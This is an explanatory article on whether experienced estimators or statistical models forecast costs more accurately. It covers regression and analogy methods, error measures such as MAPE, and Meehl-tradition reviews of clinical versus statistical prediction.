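# Expert judgement versus statistical models in cost estimation: when experienced estimators are more accurate

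## How experts and models estimate a cost, and how their errors are measured

Cost estimation means forecasting what a job will cost before the work begins. Builders do it before bidding for a contract, machine shops before quoting for a part, and software firms before promising a customer a system. A firm can ask an experienced estimator for the figure, fit a statistical model to the recorded costs of its past jobs, or do both. Psychologists, and later other researchers, have compared human judgement with formulas since the 1950s, under the name clinical versus statistical prediction. The formulas have usually done as well as the people or better, but the results in cost estimation are more mixed. Most comparisons in cost estimation come from software development, where the main cost is working time, known as effort.

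### The last step decides the label

Experts may consult old records, and models may use people's opinions as inputs, so the two can be hard to tell apart. Jørgensen (2007), in *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*, classifies estimates by the last step, where an understanding of the job is turned into a number. An estimate is expert judgement if a person does this step mentally, even if they used spreadsheets earlier, and comes from a statistical model if a fixed calculation from recorded data produces the number. Jørgensen used this rule to sort sixteen studies that compared the two, ten of which found that experts had better average accuracy.

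An estimator may break a project into activities, go through a checklist and look up similar jobs. Much of this work is open to inspection, but the step from it to a number is harder to inspect. In transcripts of estimation meetings, Jørgensen found little analytical argument at that step and a good deal of "I think that" and "I feel that". The term "expert judgement" covers both one person's hunch and a structured session that uses historical data, and most comparative studies do not describe which of these they tested.

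The models also depend on judgement for their inputs. Nobody knows exactly how large or complex a program will be before work starts, so somebody has to judge both. For example, one rule of thumb is that a "small" module of "high" complexity needs about 30 hours. Anyone who applies the rule to the same inputs gets the same answer, but "small" and "high" are opinions. If the person who supplies them is too optimistic, the model's estimate will be too low.

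### Fitting a line, or finding similar jobs

A regression model is a formula that an analyst fits to past jobs. In software it often has this form:

Effort = a × Size^b × adjustment

Size might be a count of lines of code or of function points, which measure how much the software does for its users. The number *a* sets the general level of effort, and the exponent *b* sets how effort grows with size. If *b* is above 1, large jobs take more effort per unit of size than small ones, and if it is below 1, they take less. The adjustment raises or lowers the result for factors such as complexity and the team's skill and tools. To fit *a* and *b*, analysts usually take logarithms, which turns the curve into a straight line, and then choose the line with the smallest sum of squared errors on the past jobs.

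Suppose a firm has records of five jobs, of size 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, which took 110, 190, 320, 390 and 500 hours. The best-fitting straight line is hours = 8 + 9.8 × size, which gives about 322 hours for a new job of size 32. The power form, fitted with no adjustment, has *a* = 11.94 and *b* = 0.951 and also gives about 322 hours. The choice of formula hardly matters here because the five jobs lie so close to a straight line.

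A nearest-neighbour estimate, also called estimation by analogy or case-based reasoning, needs no formula for the relation between size and effort. It takes the recorded cost of the most similar past jobs, in four steps:

1. Put every feature on a common scale, for example by subtracting the smallest recorded value and dividing by the range, so that each runs from 0 to 1. Otherwise a feature in the thousands, such as lines of code, would swamp one that runs from 1 to 5.
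2. Measure the distance from the new job to each past job: square the difference on each feature, add the squares and take the square root.
3. Pick the *k* closest jobs.
4. Average their costs, perhaps after giving closer jobs more weight or scaling each cost for the difference in size.

The example has only one feature, size. The new job is at 0.55 on the 0-to-1 scale, and its two nearest neighbours are the jobs of size 30 (at 0.50) and 40 (at 0.75). The plain average of their costs is 355 hours, 33 more than the line gives, because it counts both jobs equally even though the job of size 40 is four times as far from the new one. Weighting the two by closeness gives 334 hours. Converting each cost to hours per unit of size, averaging the two rates and multiplying by the new job's size of 32 gives about 327. The details of step four therefore change the estimate nearly as much as switching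 from regression to neighbours did. Both methods also depend on clean records, since one odd past job can tilt the line or be chosen as a neighbour.

Martin Shepperd and Chris Schofield introduced this procedure to software estimation as a fully automatic method in 1997, with a tool named ANGEL. They tested it on nine datasets covering 275 projects, estimating each project from the others in its dataset, and it matched or beat regression on every dataset. Shepperd's 2025 retrospective, *Estimating software project effort using analogies*, is much more cautious. He puts the usual *k* at 2 to 5 and still thinks the method is competitive, but the later evidence he cites is mixed. One review found nine papers in favour of analogy, seven in favour of regression and four with no clear result. Another, which counted each study and dataset separately, found 36 comparisons in favour of analogy and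 4 against. He also writes that he and Schofield had a preferred outcome, that they reported the best results without the spread around them, and that nobody can now reproduce the study because some of the data are lost and the original tool no longer runs.

Both calculations are still standard. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (Ihsine and Ihsine, 2026) uses a regression of log effort on log size and an average of three nearest neighbours as two of its three models.

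### Whose past jobs

It matters a great deal whose jobs a model's numbers describe. Calibrating a model means fitting those numbers to the past jobs of the organisation that will use it. Jørgensen distinguishes three levels of calibration.

At low calibration, the firm uses a general formula unchanged and applies standard corrections, such as adding 20% when a team uses a development method for the first time. Most commercial models work this way. At medium calibration, the firm keeps the general formula but uses its own productivity figures. At high calibration, the analyst builds the whole model from jobs completed by the firm or by firms that do similar work.

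If the five-job firm used a published formula that assumed 15 hours per unit of size, it would estimate 480 hours for the new job. The firm's own records show 1,510 hours for 150 units, or about 10 hours per unit, which lowers the estimate to 322 hours. An estimator who has worked at the firm for years has already absorbed something like this correction. Comparing that estimator with an uncalibrated model therefore partly compares the firm's own data with data from elsewhere. The expert's greater accuracy in such a comparison would be weak evidence that judgement itself is better.

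### Percentage error favours low estimates

To test a model fairly, a researcher has to estimate jobs that played no part in fitting it. With few records, the usual way is to leave out one job at a time and estimate it from the rest. For the five jobs, that gives these figures in hours:

| Size | Actual | Line through the other four | Average of two nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 100 | 255 |
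| 20 | 190 | 210 | 215 |
| 30 | 320 | 298 | 290 |
| 40 | 390 | 404 | 410 |
| 50 | 500 | 495 | 355 |

Estimates from the line are off by 14 hours on average, and estimates from the neighbours are off by 73. Nearly all of the neighbours' error comes from jobs at the two ends of the range, where every similar job lies on the same side of the one being estimated.

Most published comparisons use percentages instead of hours. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) takes the absolute difference between estimate and actual cost for each job, divides it by the actual cost, and averages the results. Software researchers usually call this the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE). Percentages let a reader compare small jobs with large ones, but dividing by the actual cost treats overestimates and underestimates differently. An estimate of half the true cost scores 50%, and an estimate of double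 scores 100%. No underestimate can score worse than 100%, while overestimates have no upper limit. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) notes that a forecast of zero every time, which scores exactly 100%, can therefore beat a serious attempt. In the table above, the neighbours overestimate the smallest job by 145 hours, which scores 132%, and underestimate the largest by the same amount, which scores 29%.

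This gives low estimates an advantage. If two jobs look identical beforehand but one takes 100 hours and the other 300, an estimate of 100, 200 or 300 hours for both will miss by an average of 100 hours. The MAPE, however, is 33% for the estimate of 100 hours, 67% for 200 and 100% for 300. A method that habitually estimates low can therefore look more accurate than one that gets the average right, and this applies to an optimistic expert as much as to a model.

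The slant has changed published conclusions. Shepperd and MacDonell (2012), in *Evaluating Prediction Systems in Software Project Estimation*, reanalysed Telecom1, an 18-project dataset from the 1997 paper. The nearest-neighbour method had easily beaten regression on MAPE, at 38.8% against 85.6%. Regression was slightly better on average absolute error, at 124.7 against 136.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the discrepancy between the two measures came from a single project with an actual effort of 992, for which the nearest-neighbour estimate was 123. That estimate was far too low, but it counts as an error of less than 90% in MAPE.

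Shepperd and MacDonell propose to measure absolute error against random guessing. A "guess" for a job is simply the actual cost of another job drawn at random from the same records. The computer repeats this many times, typically a thousand, and averages the absolute errors. The method's standardised accuracy is then

(1 − its average absolute error ÷ the average absolute error of guessing) × 100

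so that 100 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing and a negative score is worse. For the five-job firm, guessing misses by 196 hours on average, which gives the line a score of 93 and the two neighbours 63. When they rescored a study of 16 telecoms projects that Shepperd had co-written, both methods came out below zero, at −17 and −3. The original paper had reported one as an improvement on the other, and nothing in its error figures had warned readers that neither was predicting anything.

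Another remedy is to take the difference between the logarithms of the estimate and the actual cost, as Ihsine and Ihsine do. Estimates of half and double the actual cost then have an error of the same size, 0.69. *Enhancing Analogy-Based Software Effort Estimation with Firefly Algorithm Optimization* (2025) still lists MMRE first among its measures. Much of the older literature reports only MMRE, so a small gap in MAPE between experts and models should carry little weight unless the study also shows whether each tends to estimate too high or too low.

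### Bids, budgets and most likely costs

All these measures are meant for forecasts of the actual cost, but estimates often serve other purposes. A bid should be low enough to win the job and high enough to leave a profit. A budget usually includes a reserve, because the firm wants to be fairly sure of staying within it. Only an estimate of the most likely cost is purely a forecast. A competent estimator can therefore give three different numbers for the same job, each right for its purpose.

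The gaps are large because costs have a long upper tail, and a job can go over its estimate by far more than it can come in under. In *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen gives the example of a project whose most likely effort is 90 to 110 person-months. The estimate with an even chance of not being exceeded is 110 to 130 person-months, and the one with an 85% chance is 130 to 150. He also asked 423 software developers what they had meant by estimates they had just given. Of these, 37% said they meant the effort needed if few or no problems came up, 27% the most likely effort, 5% the even-chance figure and 9% a figure they were unlikely to exceed. The rest meant something else or could not say.

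Comparing estimates of the most likely effort with estimates that include a risk buffer can create a false difference in accuracy. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, in *Software Effort Estimation Terminology*, logged 32 projects at one Norwegian firm and asked for the most likely effort each time. Only six estimates were clearly for the most likely effort, and those projects overran by 11% on average. Another seventeen estimates typically included a risk buffer, and those projects came in 8% under. After the researchers removed the buffers, the seventeen overran by about 10%, much like the six. If experts had supplied the seventeen buffered estimates and a model the other six, a careless reader would have concluded that experts overestimate and models underestimate.

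Ordinary regression estimates the mean cost, while regression on logarithms comes closer to the median, which the actual cost is equally likely to exceed or fall below. Jørgensen, in *Measurement of Software Development Effort Estimation Bias*, describes an imaginary project whose possible effort has a mean of 236 hours, a median of 209 and a most likely value of 162. If an expert correctly estimates the most likely value and a model correctly estimates the mean, which one scores better depends on the error measure. Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl (2022), in *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)*, show that when effort has roughly this lopsided (log-normal) shape, the most likely value has the lowest expected MAPE. MAPE is therefore a fair test of people who were asked for the most likely effort, which weakens the case against it, but an unfair test of a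 model that estimates the mean. Absolute error isn't neutral either, because it favours estimates of the median.

Comparing an estimate with the actual cost can also be misleading, because the project may not have delivered what was estimated. At the Norwegian firm, seven of the 32 projects delivered over 10% more or less than planned, and correcting for the added functions cut one project's overrun from 50% to 10%. Grimstad and colleagues also describe a project that one of them worked on, which finished on time and on budget because the team cut back the testing. Its estimate would have been counted as accurate if compared only with the recorded hours.

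## Reviews of clinical versus statistical prediction

### Burgess's parole score

In the oldest comparison in this literature, from the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons to see which facts about them were associated with breaking parole. He used 21 factors, including age, type of offence, previous offences and whether the man had held a job. Each man received one point or none for each factor, and his score was the total. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reprints Burgess's table for 1,000 men. One of the 68 men with 16 or more points violated parole, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

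Two prison psychiatrists had also judged each man likely to violate parole, unlikely to violate it, or uncertain. Burgess treated a score of ten or more as a prediction of success. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the share of predictions that came true:

| | Men expected to succeed | Men expected to violate |
|---|---|---|
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |
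| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

The score matched or beat both psychiatrists in both columns. It also covered every man, while the psychiatrists were undecided about a sizeable fraction, presumably the harder cases.

In absolute terms the score did not predict well. According to the table, 285 of the 1,000 men violated parole, so a board that expected every man to succeed would have been correct for 71.5% of them, compared with 72.2% for the ten-point rule. The score could pick out small groups at very high or very low risk, but most men fell in between. Schuessler cites a later check of 22 published parole tables, which on average made only 16% fewer errors than always predicting the more common outcome.

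The test may also have overstated the score's accuracy. According to Schuessler, a man earned a point for belonging to a category with a below-average violation rate in the same records, so Burgess tested the score on the cases he had used to build it. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) say instead that experts judged which factors were favourable, and they consider the problem negligible in so large a sample.

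Later tables of the same kind had a different problem in that they went out of date, as a firm's old job records can. Illinois built a new table from men paroled between 1925 and 1935. When the sociologist Lloyd Ohlin compared it with results for 8,013 men paroled from 1936 to 1944, it predicted too many parole violations, because violation rates had fallen at every score. Ohlin restored reasonable accuracy by revising the table each year with the newest results.

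### Meehl's question

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected Burgess's study and others like it in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In Recht's restatement, Meehl asked whether a formula or a clinician predicts more accurately, given a fixed collection of data and a small set of possible outcomes. Meehl separated how people gather data from how they combine them. A formula can include an interviewer's impression, and a clinician can use a test score. He compared only the ways of combining data, the last step, which Jørgensen also uses to classify cost estimates.

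A 1941 study by Wittman found that a statistical scale could predict far better than experts even when many of its inputs were matters of judgement. The scale predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy by adding up 30 ratings from their social histories and psychiatric examinations. Some ratings were close to plain fact, such as how long the illness had lasted. Others were vague inferences of the kind psychiatrists made every day, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. The hospital's psychiatrists made their own forecasts at a conference before treatment. The scale was correct for about 85% of the 139 patients who did not improve and 90% of the 56 who went into remission, while the psychiatrists were correct for about 49% and 52% respectively. Similarly, a cost model is not necessarily at a disadvantage because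 it depends on somebody's opinion of a job's complexity.

Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons, and the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them. (He had counted one as a win for the clinicians, but a critic showed the next year that its statistics were inflated and the result was a tie.) In several studies the clinicians had more information than the formula used. In 1943, Sarbin asked college counsellors to predict the grades of new students. His formula used only an aptitude score and the student's school record. The counsellors had these plus interest and personality tests, further aptitude tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and significantly less accurate for men.

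Meehl also proposed rules for a fair comparison, and *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) restates them. Chance patterns in the cases used to fit the formula must not inflate its measured accuracy. Researchers can guard against this by testing the formula on new cases, giving every factor equal weight, or using a very large sample. The clinician and the formula should also have exactly the same data. Researchers have mostly followed the first rule but have often broken the second, nearly always by giving the clinician more data.

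If clinicians have more information than the statistical model and still predict less accurately, lack of information cannot be the reason. If they predict more accurately, it is unclear whether they combined the facts better or had better facts. Many comparisons in cost estimation have this problem, because an estimator who has talked to the customer knows things that are not in the model's inputs.

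### How often the formula won

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the largest of the meta-analyses. The researchers looked for every study in English since the 1920s that predicted health or human behaviour both by human judgement and by a mechanical method. They counted as mechanical any procedure that always gives the same answer from the same data, including regression equations and simple tallies like Burgess's. Both methods had to make predictions about the same people, and the clinicians had to have at least the data that the formula had. The researchers also left out some comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict the difficult cases, as Burgess's psychiatrists had done.

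The review covered 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons, on subjects including medical diagnosis, success in training and the bankruptcy of firms. Each study counted once, represented by the median of its differences. Grove and Meehl, who had reported the main results in advance, counted one method as better only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, for example hit rates of 60% and 50%. On that basis, the formula was better in 64 studies, the clinicians were better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in 64. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The split varies somewhat with the method of analysis. In the published versions, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%.

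Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a narrower review in 2006. They compared mental health practitioners with statistical formulas, excluding other mechanical rules, and found 67 studies from 56 years of research. In the 48 comparisons that met their strictest standards, the formulas were 13% more accurate. According to Recht, 52% of these comparisons favoured the formula, 38% were close and 10% favoured the clinician.

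Hiring is closer to ordinary business. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) reviews 17 studies with 25 samples of job applicants, employees and students. Each study had to report how well a formula and a human judge predicted the same outcome. The researchers matched the information available to each as closely as they could, never let the formula use facts that the judge lacked, and excluded formulas whose makers had chosen the inputs after seeing which ones worked. They measured accuracy by the correlation between prediction and outcome, which is 0 when there is no relation and 1 when the relation is perfect.

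| Outcome | Formula | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Training results | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

These judges knew the jobs and organisations, and many had more information about the applicants than the formula used. An experienced estimator has much the same advantages over a model, so the gap for job performance counts against the idea that inside knowledge is enough. The gap is less certain for some of the other outcomes. Under the strictest correction for overfitting, it disappeared for two of the five, although the judges were not more accurate than the formula on either.

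Recent reviews from medicine are much more favourable to experts. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 46 comparisons of doctors with diagnostic rules, covering 13 conditions. The rule and the doctors missed a similar share of cases in 36 comparisons. The rule missed fewer cases in only two, where it did so by wrongly classifying more healthy people as ill.

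Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies of predictions about patients' outcomes. Most of the studies measured how often a patient who went on to have the outcome had been given a higher risk than one who did not. A typical model ranked 73% of such pairs correctly and a typical clinician 71%. Of 124 comparisons, 47% showed no significant difference, 28% favoured the clinicians and 25% the models. The reviewers rated 39 of the 41 studies at high risk of bias, so these figures cannot overturn the older ones, but they make it hard to argue that formulas have a large and general advantage in current medical practice.

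### The studies that clinicians won

Grove and Meehl had hoped to find a field in which clinicians were reliably better, but found none. The eight studies that favoured clinicians came from different areas, involved different kinds of clinicians and had no obvious characteristic in common. Grove and Meehl attribute these results to a mixture of chance, since a few odd results are likely among 136 studies, and the extra data that clinicians often had.

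The explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known. Having more data cannot be enough, because clinicians had more data in most of the studies, including many in which they were no more accurate than the formula. The extra data would make clinicians more accurate only if they were strongly related to the outcome and missing from the formula. Meehl's example was a man who regularly goes to the cinema but has broken his leg, so his habit no longer predicts whether he will go this Friday.

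Dawes and colleagues describe two medical studies from 1989 that fit this account. In one, an intensive care specialist forecast patients' outcomes better than APACHE-II, a standard score based on physiological measurements and chronic illness. The specialist had taken a history, examined the patient and looked at the X-rays and laboratory results. In the other, doctors who saw the patients diagnosed them more accurately than a calculation using Bayes' formula. Dawes and colleagues suspect that the doctors noticed valid signs at the bedside that the calculations could not use. They add that a later version, APACHE-III, was better than doctors at predicting who would survive to leave hospital.

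Judges had the higher correlation in only one of the 25 samples that Kuncel and colleagues list, a 1964 study of 38 students. The correlation was 0.74 for faculty ratings and 0.54 for the formula. The faculty had seen a measure of achievement that the formula did not include. This small sample is also why the table shows almost no gap for "other academic results". Without it, the judges' average falls from 0.46 to about 0.38, and the formula's hardly changes.

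A firm deciding what to do about its model should consider whether its estimator is more accurate because of better reasoning or better information, though this doesn't matter if it only wants an accurate figure for the next job. If the estimator's advantage comes from a fact that the firm could record for every job, such as whether the customer has changed the specification before, the firm can add that fact to the model and may no longer have a reason to prefer the estimator. If the decisive facts are different each time, the firm can't add them to the model as a variable.

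### Interviews, experience and other influences

More information did not always help the clinicians, and interviews seem to have made their predictions less accurate. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively poorly when the data included a clinical interview. A Pennsylvania parole study, which Dawes and colleagues recount, shows how little an interview can add. Interviewers saw each prisoner's file, met him and rated his prospects, and the parole board followed their recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of the parolees failed in some way over the next year. No interviewer rating had a correlation above 0.06 with any of the outcomes. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of prison rule violations reached 0.22, which is also weak. The interviewers did better at predicting the seriousness of any new crime. Their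 ratings of how violent a man might be had a correlation of 0.27 with it, but a record of whether he had used heroin had a correlation of 0.45.

Dawes also ran a test on his own colleagues at the University of Oregon. He had found that a formula could have screened out 55% of the applicants for graduate study whom the admissions committee rejected, without excluding anyone it accepted. The following year he told the committee that it would see only applicants who had passed this screen, but he secretly included some who had failed it and had a particular strength that grades and test scores did not show. Nobody on the committee noticed, or rated any of these applicants highly enough to give them a chance of admission. For each of their special strengths, an applicant who had passed the screen had a comparable one. The test shows that the screen agreed with the committee, but not whether the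 rejected applicants would have done well.

None of the reviews directly tests why a doctor's examination helped when a parole interview did not. One difference is that the examination produced facts about the patient's present condition, while the interviewers formed an impression of someone's character. If this difference is the reason, an estimator should gain more from inspecting a site or reading the drawings than from a reassuring meeting with the customer.

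According to Grove and Meehl, years of practice and of professional training made surprisingly little difference to how accurate clinicians were compared with the formula. In research on clinicians alone, those with more experience or education were also only slightly more accurate, by about 0.12 of a standard deviation in studies from 1970 to 1996 and 0.16 in studies from 1997 to 2010. These findings are not enough to show that experience matters as little for estimators, because a clinician may never learn what happened to a patient, while a firm usually finds out what a job cost.

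The choice of formula mattered somewhat more. Grove and Meehl report that regression did best and that simple unweighted sums did noticeably worse. Formulas that let one factor change the effect of another also did better on average, but nearly all of that difference came from a single study of psychiatric diagnosis that tried an extremely large number of formulas. Without that study, the difference was about two percentage points. Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that the size of the formula's advantage varied with the type of prediction, the setting in which the data were gathered, the type of formula and the amount of information available to the judge and to the formula. Grove and colleagues, by contrast, found that the formula's advantage was consistent across tasks, types of judge and types of data, apart from the poorer results with interviews.

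### What carries over to costs

None of these reviews set out to cover cost estimation. Their questions differ from it in subject and in form, and the difference in form matters more. Parole, diagnosis and bankruptcy have yes-or-no outcomes, and most of the other outcomes are grades or ratings of people. Meehl meant his conclusion for questions with a short list of possible answers and, as Recht notes, considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended ones.

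Mistakes in predicting yes-or-no outcomes usually count the same, but cost errors vary in size, and a few can outweigh all the others. Suppose a formula comes 20 hours closer than an estimator on each of nine jobs, and the estimator comes 300 hours closer on a tenth. The formula wins nine of the ten comparisons, but the estimator's total error is 120 hours smaller. Most people remember this literature as a count of wins, which would not show this difference in total error.

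Correlations and rankings also don't show whether estimates are too high or too low overall, which matters for costs. An estimator who puts every job at half its true cost has a perfect correlation with the actual costs and ranks all the jobs correctly, but a firm that set its prices from those estimates would soon go bankrupt. The comparisons by Kuncel and colleagues therefore cannot show whether judges or formulas get the overall level right. Only four of the studies that Colunga-Lozano and colleagues reviewed compared how well judges' and models' predicted risks matched actual rates, and there the models did better. This is weak evidence that formulas may have a larger advantage on level than on ranking.

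Hardly anyone in these studies had to estimate a quantity with a long upper tail. The nearest case is a 1972 study by Einhorn, also described by Dawes and colleagues, of how long patients lived after a diagnosis of Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. Pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then rated overall severity. The overall rating had almost no relation to survival time, while a formula that combined the nine ratings had a modest one. Because the pathologists did not estimate survival time itself, the study provides little evidence about how well people judge a long-tailed quantity directly.

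The inputs were also better defined than in most cost estimation. Every prisoner's file in Burgess's study contained the same 21 facts. Before a building or a program exists, somebody has to work out what it will consist of, and two estimators may produce different lists. Burgess also had thousands of cases, while software researchers have fitted models to as few as 18 projects. Kuncel and colleagues argue that a firm with a small sample can take its weights from published research or from the pooled opinion of experts. That works for hiring, where employers everywhere use the same few tests, but it is harder for a firm whose past projects have little in common with anyone else's.

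A 1976 study by Libby is probably the closest these reviews come to commercial estimating. Bank loan officers looked at financial information on 60 firms and predicted which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time and a statistical method 82%. The officers had the firms' accounts and a choice of two answers, whereas an estimator often starts with an incomplete description and has to produce a number.

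## Why formulas usually win, and what an expert must know to beat them

Grove and Meehl give the two standard reasons why people such as Libby's loan officers lose to a formula. People give facts the wrong weight, and they apply their own weights inconsistently. Grove and Meehl compare this with a supermarket till, where nobody guesses the total by looking over the basket, because everyone accepts that a machine adds better than a person. A more complicated pricing rule would not make guessing any more attractive.

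An estimator who adds 40% whenever the customer is new, when the firm's records justify only 15%, is giving that factor the wrong weight, and anyone with the records can correct it. An estimator who adds 30% for a new customer on Monday but nothing on Thursday, given the same job description, is being inconsistent. This error follows no pattern, so nobody can correct it in a single estimate, though averaging several estimates reduces it.

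### A formula that imitates the judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, removed the inconsistency without changing the weights. He used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic, seeing only the patient's 11 scores on a personality test. All the patients had been diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a regression to each psychologist's ratings, ignoring the true diagnoses. Each of the 29 resulting formulas used one psychologist's weights, good or bad, but always gave the same answer for the same scores.

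The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas that imitated them. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 25 of the 29 cases. Grove and Meehl write that this was true for every clinician, but Goldberg found that only in one sample of 200 patients. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

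Goldberg also gives an equation for how much the imitation should gain:

Gain = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcome and the best linear formula for it.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula that imitates them.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from their own formula in the right direction.

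The averages in this study were 0.46 for Rₑ, 0.77 for Rₛ, 0.68 for G and 0.08 for C. Removing the inconsistency therefore raises accuracy by 0.072, while losing the judge's useful departures lowers it by 0.045. The net gain is 0.027, close to what Goldberg observed.

C matters most for cost estimation. The psychologists had only the 11 scores, so departing from a linear formula could help them only if they saw a pattern in the scores that the formula missed. Goldberg found a slight benefit from such departures, but Dawes and colleagues say that studies of this kind consistently find none. An estimator who has inspected the site has a much better reason to depart from a formula, because the imitation would discard whatever the visit revealed. If the other values stayed the same, a C above about 0.13 would make the estimator more accurate than the imitation.

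The gain from imitation was also small. Averaging the judgements of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35, higher than the typical imitation achieved. A formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. A firm with several estimators might therefore gain more by averaging their figures than by modelling one of them, although each of them would then have to estimate every job.

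### Equal weights

Goldberg's result suggests that the psychologists had sound weights and applied them unevenly. In 1979 Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested whether the judges' weights were any better than arbitrary ones. He and Bernard Corrigan had put the predictors in each of five studies on a common scale and decided in advance which way each should count. They then drew the weights at random, 10,000 times per study. They also tried giving every predictor the same weight. These are the correlations with the true values:

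| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
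| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

On average, random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better than both. Dawes concludes that experts are useful for knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but are poor at combining them. The exact weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same facts tend to give similar results. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80.

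According to Dawes, fitted regression weights also need 15 or 20 cases per predictor before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. By that standard, the 18 projects in the Telecom1 dataset would be enough for one predictor.

Equal weights suit cost estimation less well than these examples suggest. Many of Dawes's predictors were about equally important, but the size of a job usually matters far more than anything else in the record. In the extreme case where a record has ten unrelated features and only size affects the cost, an equally weighted sum of the features has a correlation of just 0.32 with the cost. The sum also has no units, so a firm still needs past costs to turn it into hours or money.

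Libby's study was the only published failure of judge models that Dawes knew of. Its models of loan officers classified 72% of the firms correctly, compared with 74% for the officers themselves. Goldberg noticed that many of the financial ratios were highly skewed. After he rescaled them and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. Cost records are skewed in much the same way, so an expert may beat a model fitted to raw hours only because the analyst did not take logarithms first.

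### Recht's argument from the scoring rule

Recht argues that the formula's advantage follows from the rules of the comparison, whatever the psychology. His argument has five steps:

1. Everyone predicts from the same recorded data. Put all cases with identical data into one group. Since nothing in the data distinguishes them, they should all receive the same prediction, p.
2. In each group, some share of the cases, q, turns out to be a "yes".
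3. The comparison uses average scores. If S(p, 1) is the score for predicting p when the answer is yes, and S(p, 0) the score when it is no, the group's average is q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).
4. The best p therefore depends only on q and the scoring rule. Nothing else about the individual cases can improve it.
5. Nobody knows q beforehand, but if new cases resemble old ones, the share among the old cases is a reasonable estimate of it.

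Suppose 70% of a firm's small jobs for new customers overrun, and the penalty for each prediction is its squared difference from the result, counting an overrun as 1 and no overrun as 0. Predicting 0.7 every time gives an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for predicting an overrun every time. If an estimator tries to pick out the exceptions with no information to go on, predicting an overrun for 70% of the jobs and none for the rest, they will be wrong 42% of the time and have an average penalty of 0.42. Similarly, the best cost estimate for a group of jobs under squared error is their average cost.

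An estimator who relies on 20 years of past jobs assumes, as a formula does, that new jobs resemble old ones. Estimators often object to formulas because no two jobs are alike, but that objection also applies to their own experience. Recht quotes the epidemiologist Bradford Hill, who told doctors in 1952 that if every patient is unique, a doctor's own experience of earlier patients is no guide to treatment.

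The argument proves that the best possible rule is statistical, but the formula a firm actually has may be far from that rule. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 groups, as Grove and Meehl point out, and a firm with 50 past jobs will have no records for most of them. It has to fill the gaps by assuming some regular relation, such as a straight line, which may be wrong. Recht adds that missing data and irrelevant features make formulas less accurate. Formulas also go out of date, as the Illinois parole tables did, although Grove and Meehl reply that an expert's experience does too. Still, even without extra information, an expert with a good sense of how cost grows with size could beat a formula fitted to a dozen jobs.

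The first step fails when the estimator knows something that the model's inputs leave out. Suppose half of a firm's bathroom refits cost 80 and the other half cost 120 because those houses have old lead pipes, which the firm doesn't record. The model's best estimate is 100, which is wrong by 20 every time. An estimator who looks under the floor can be exactly right, which cuts the squared error from 400 to 0 and takes no special talent for weighing evidence. The best rule for someone who knows about the pipes is still a statistical one, as Recht's argument implies, but the firm doesn't have the data to work it out.

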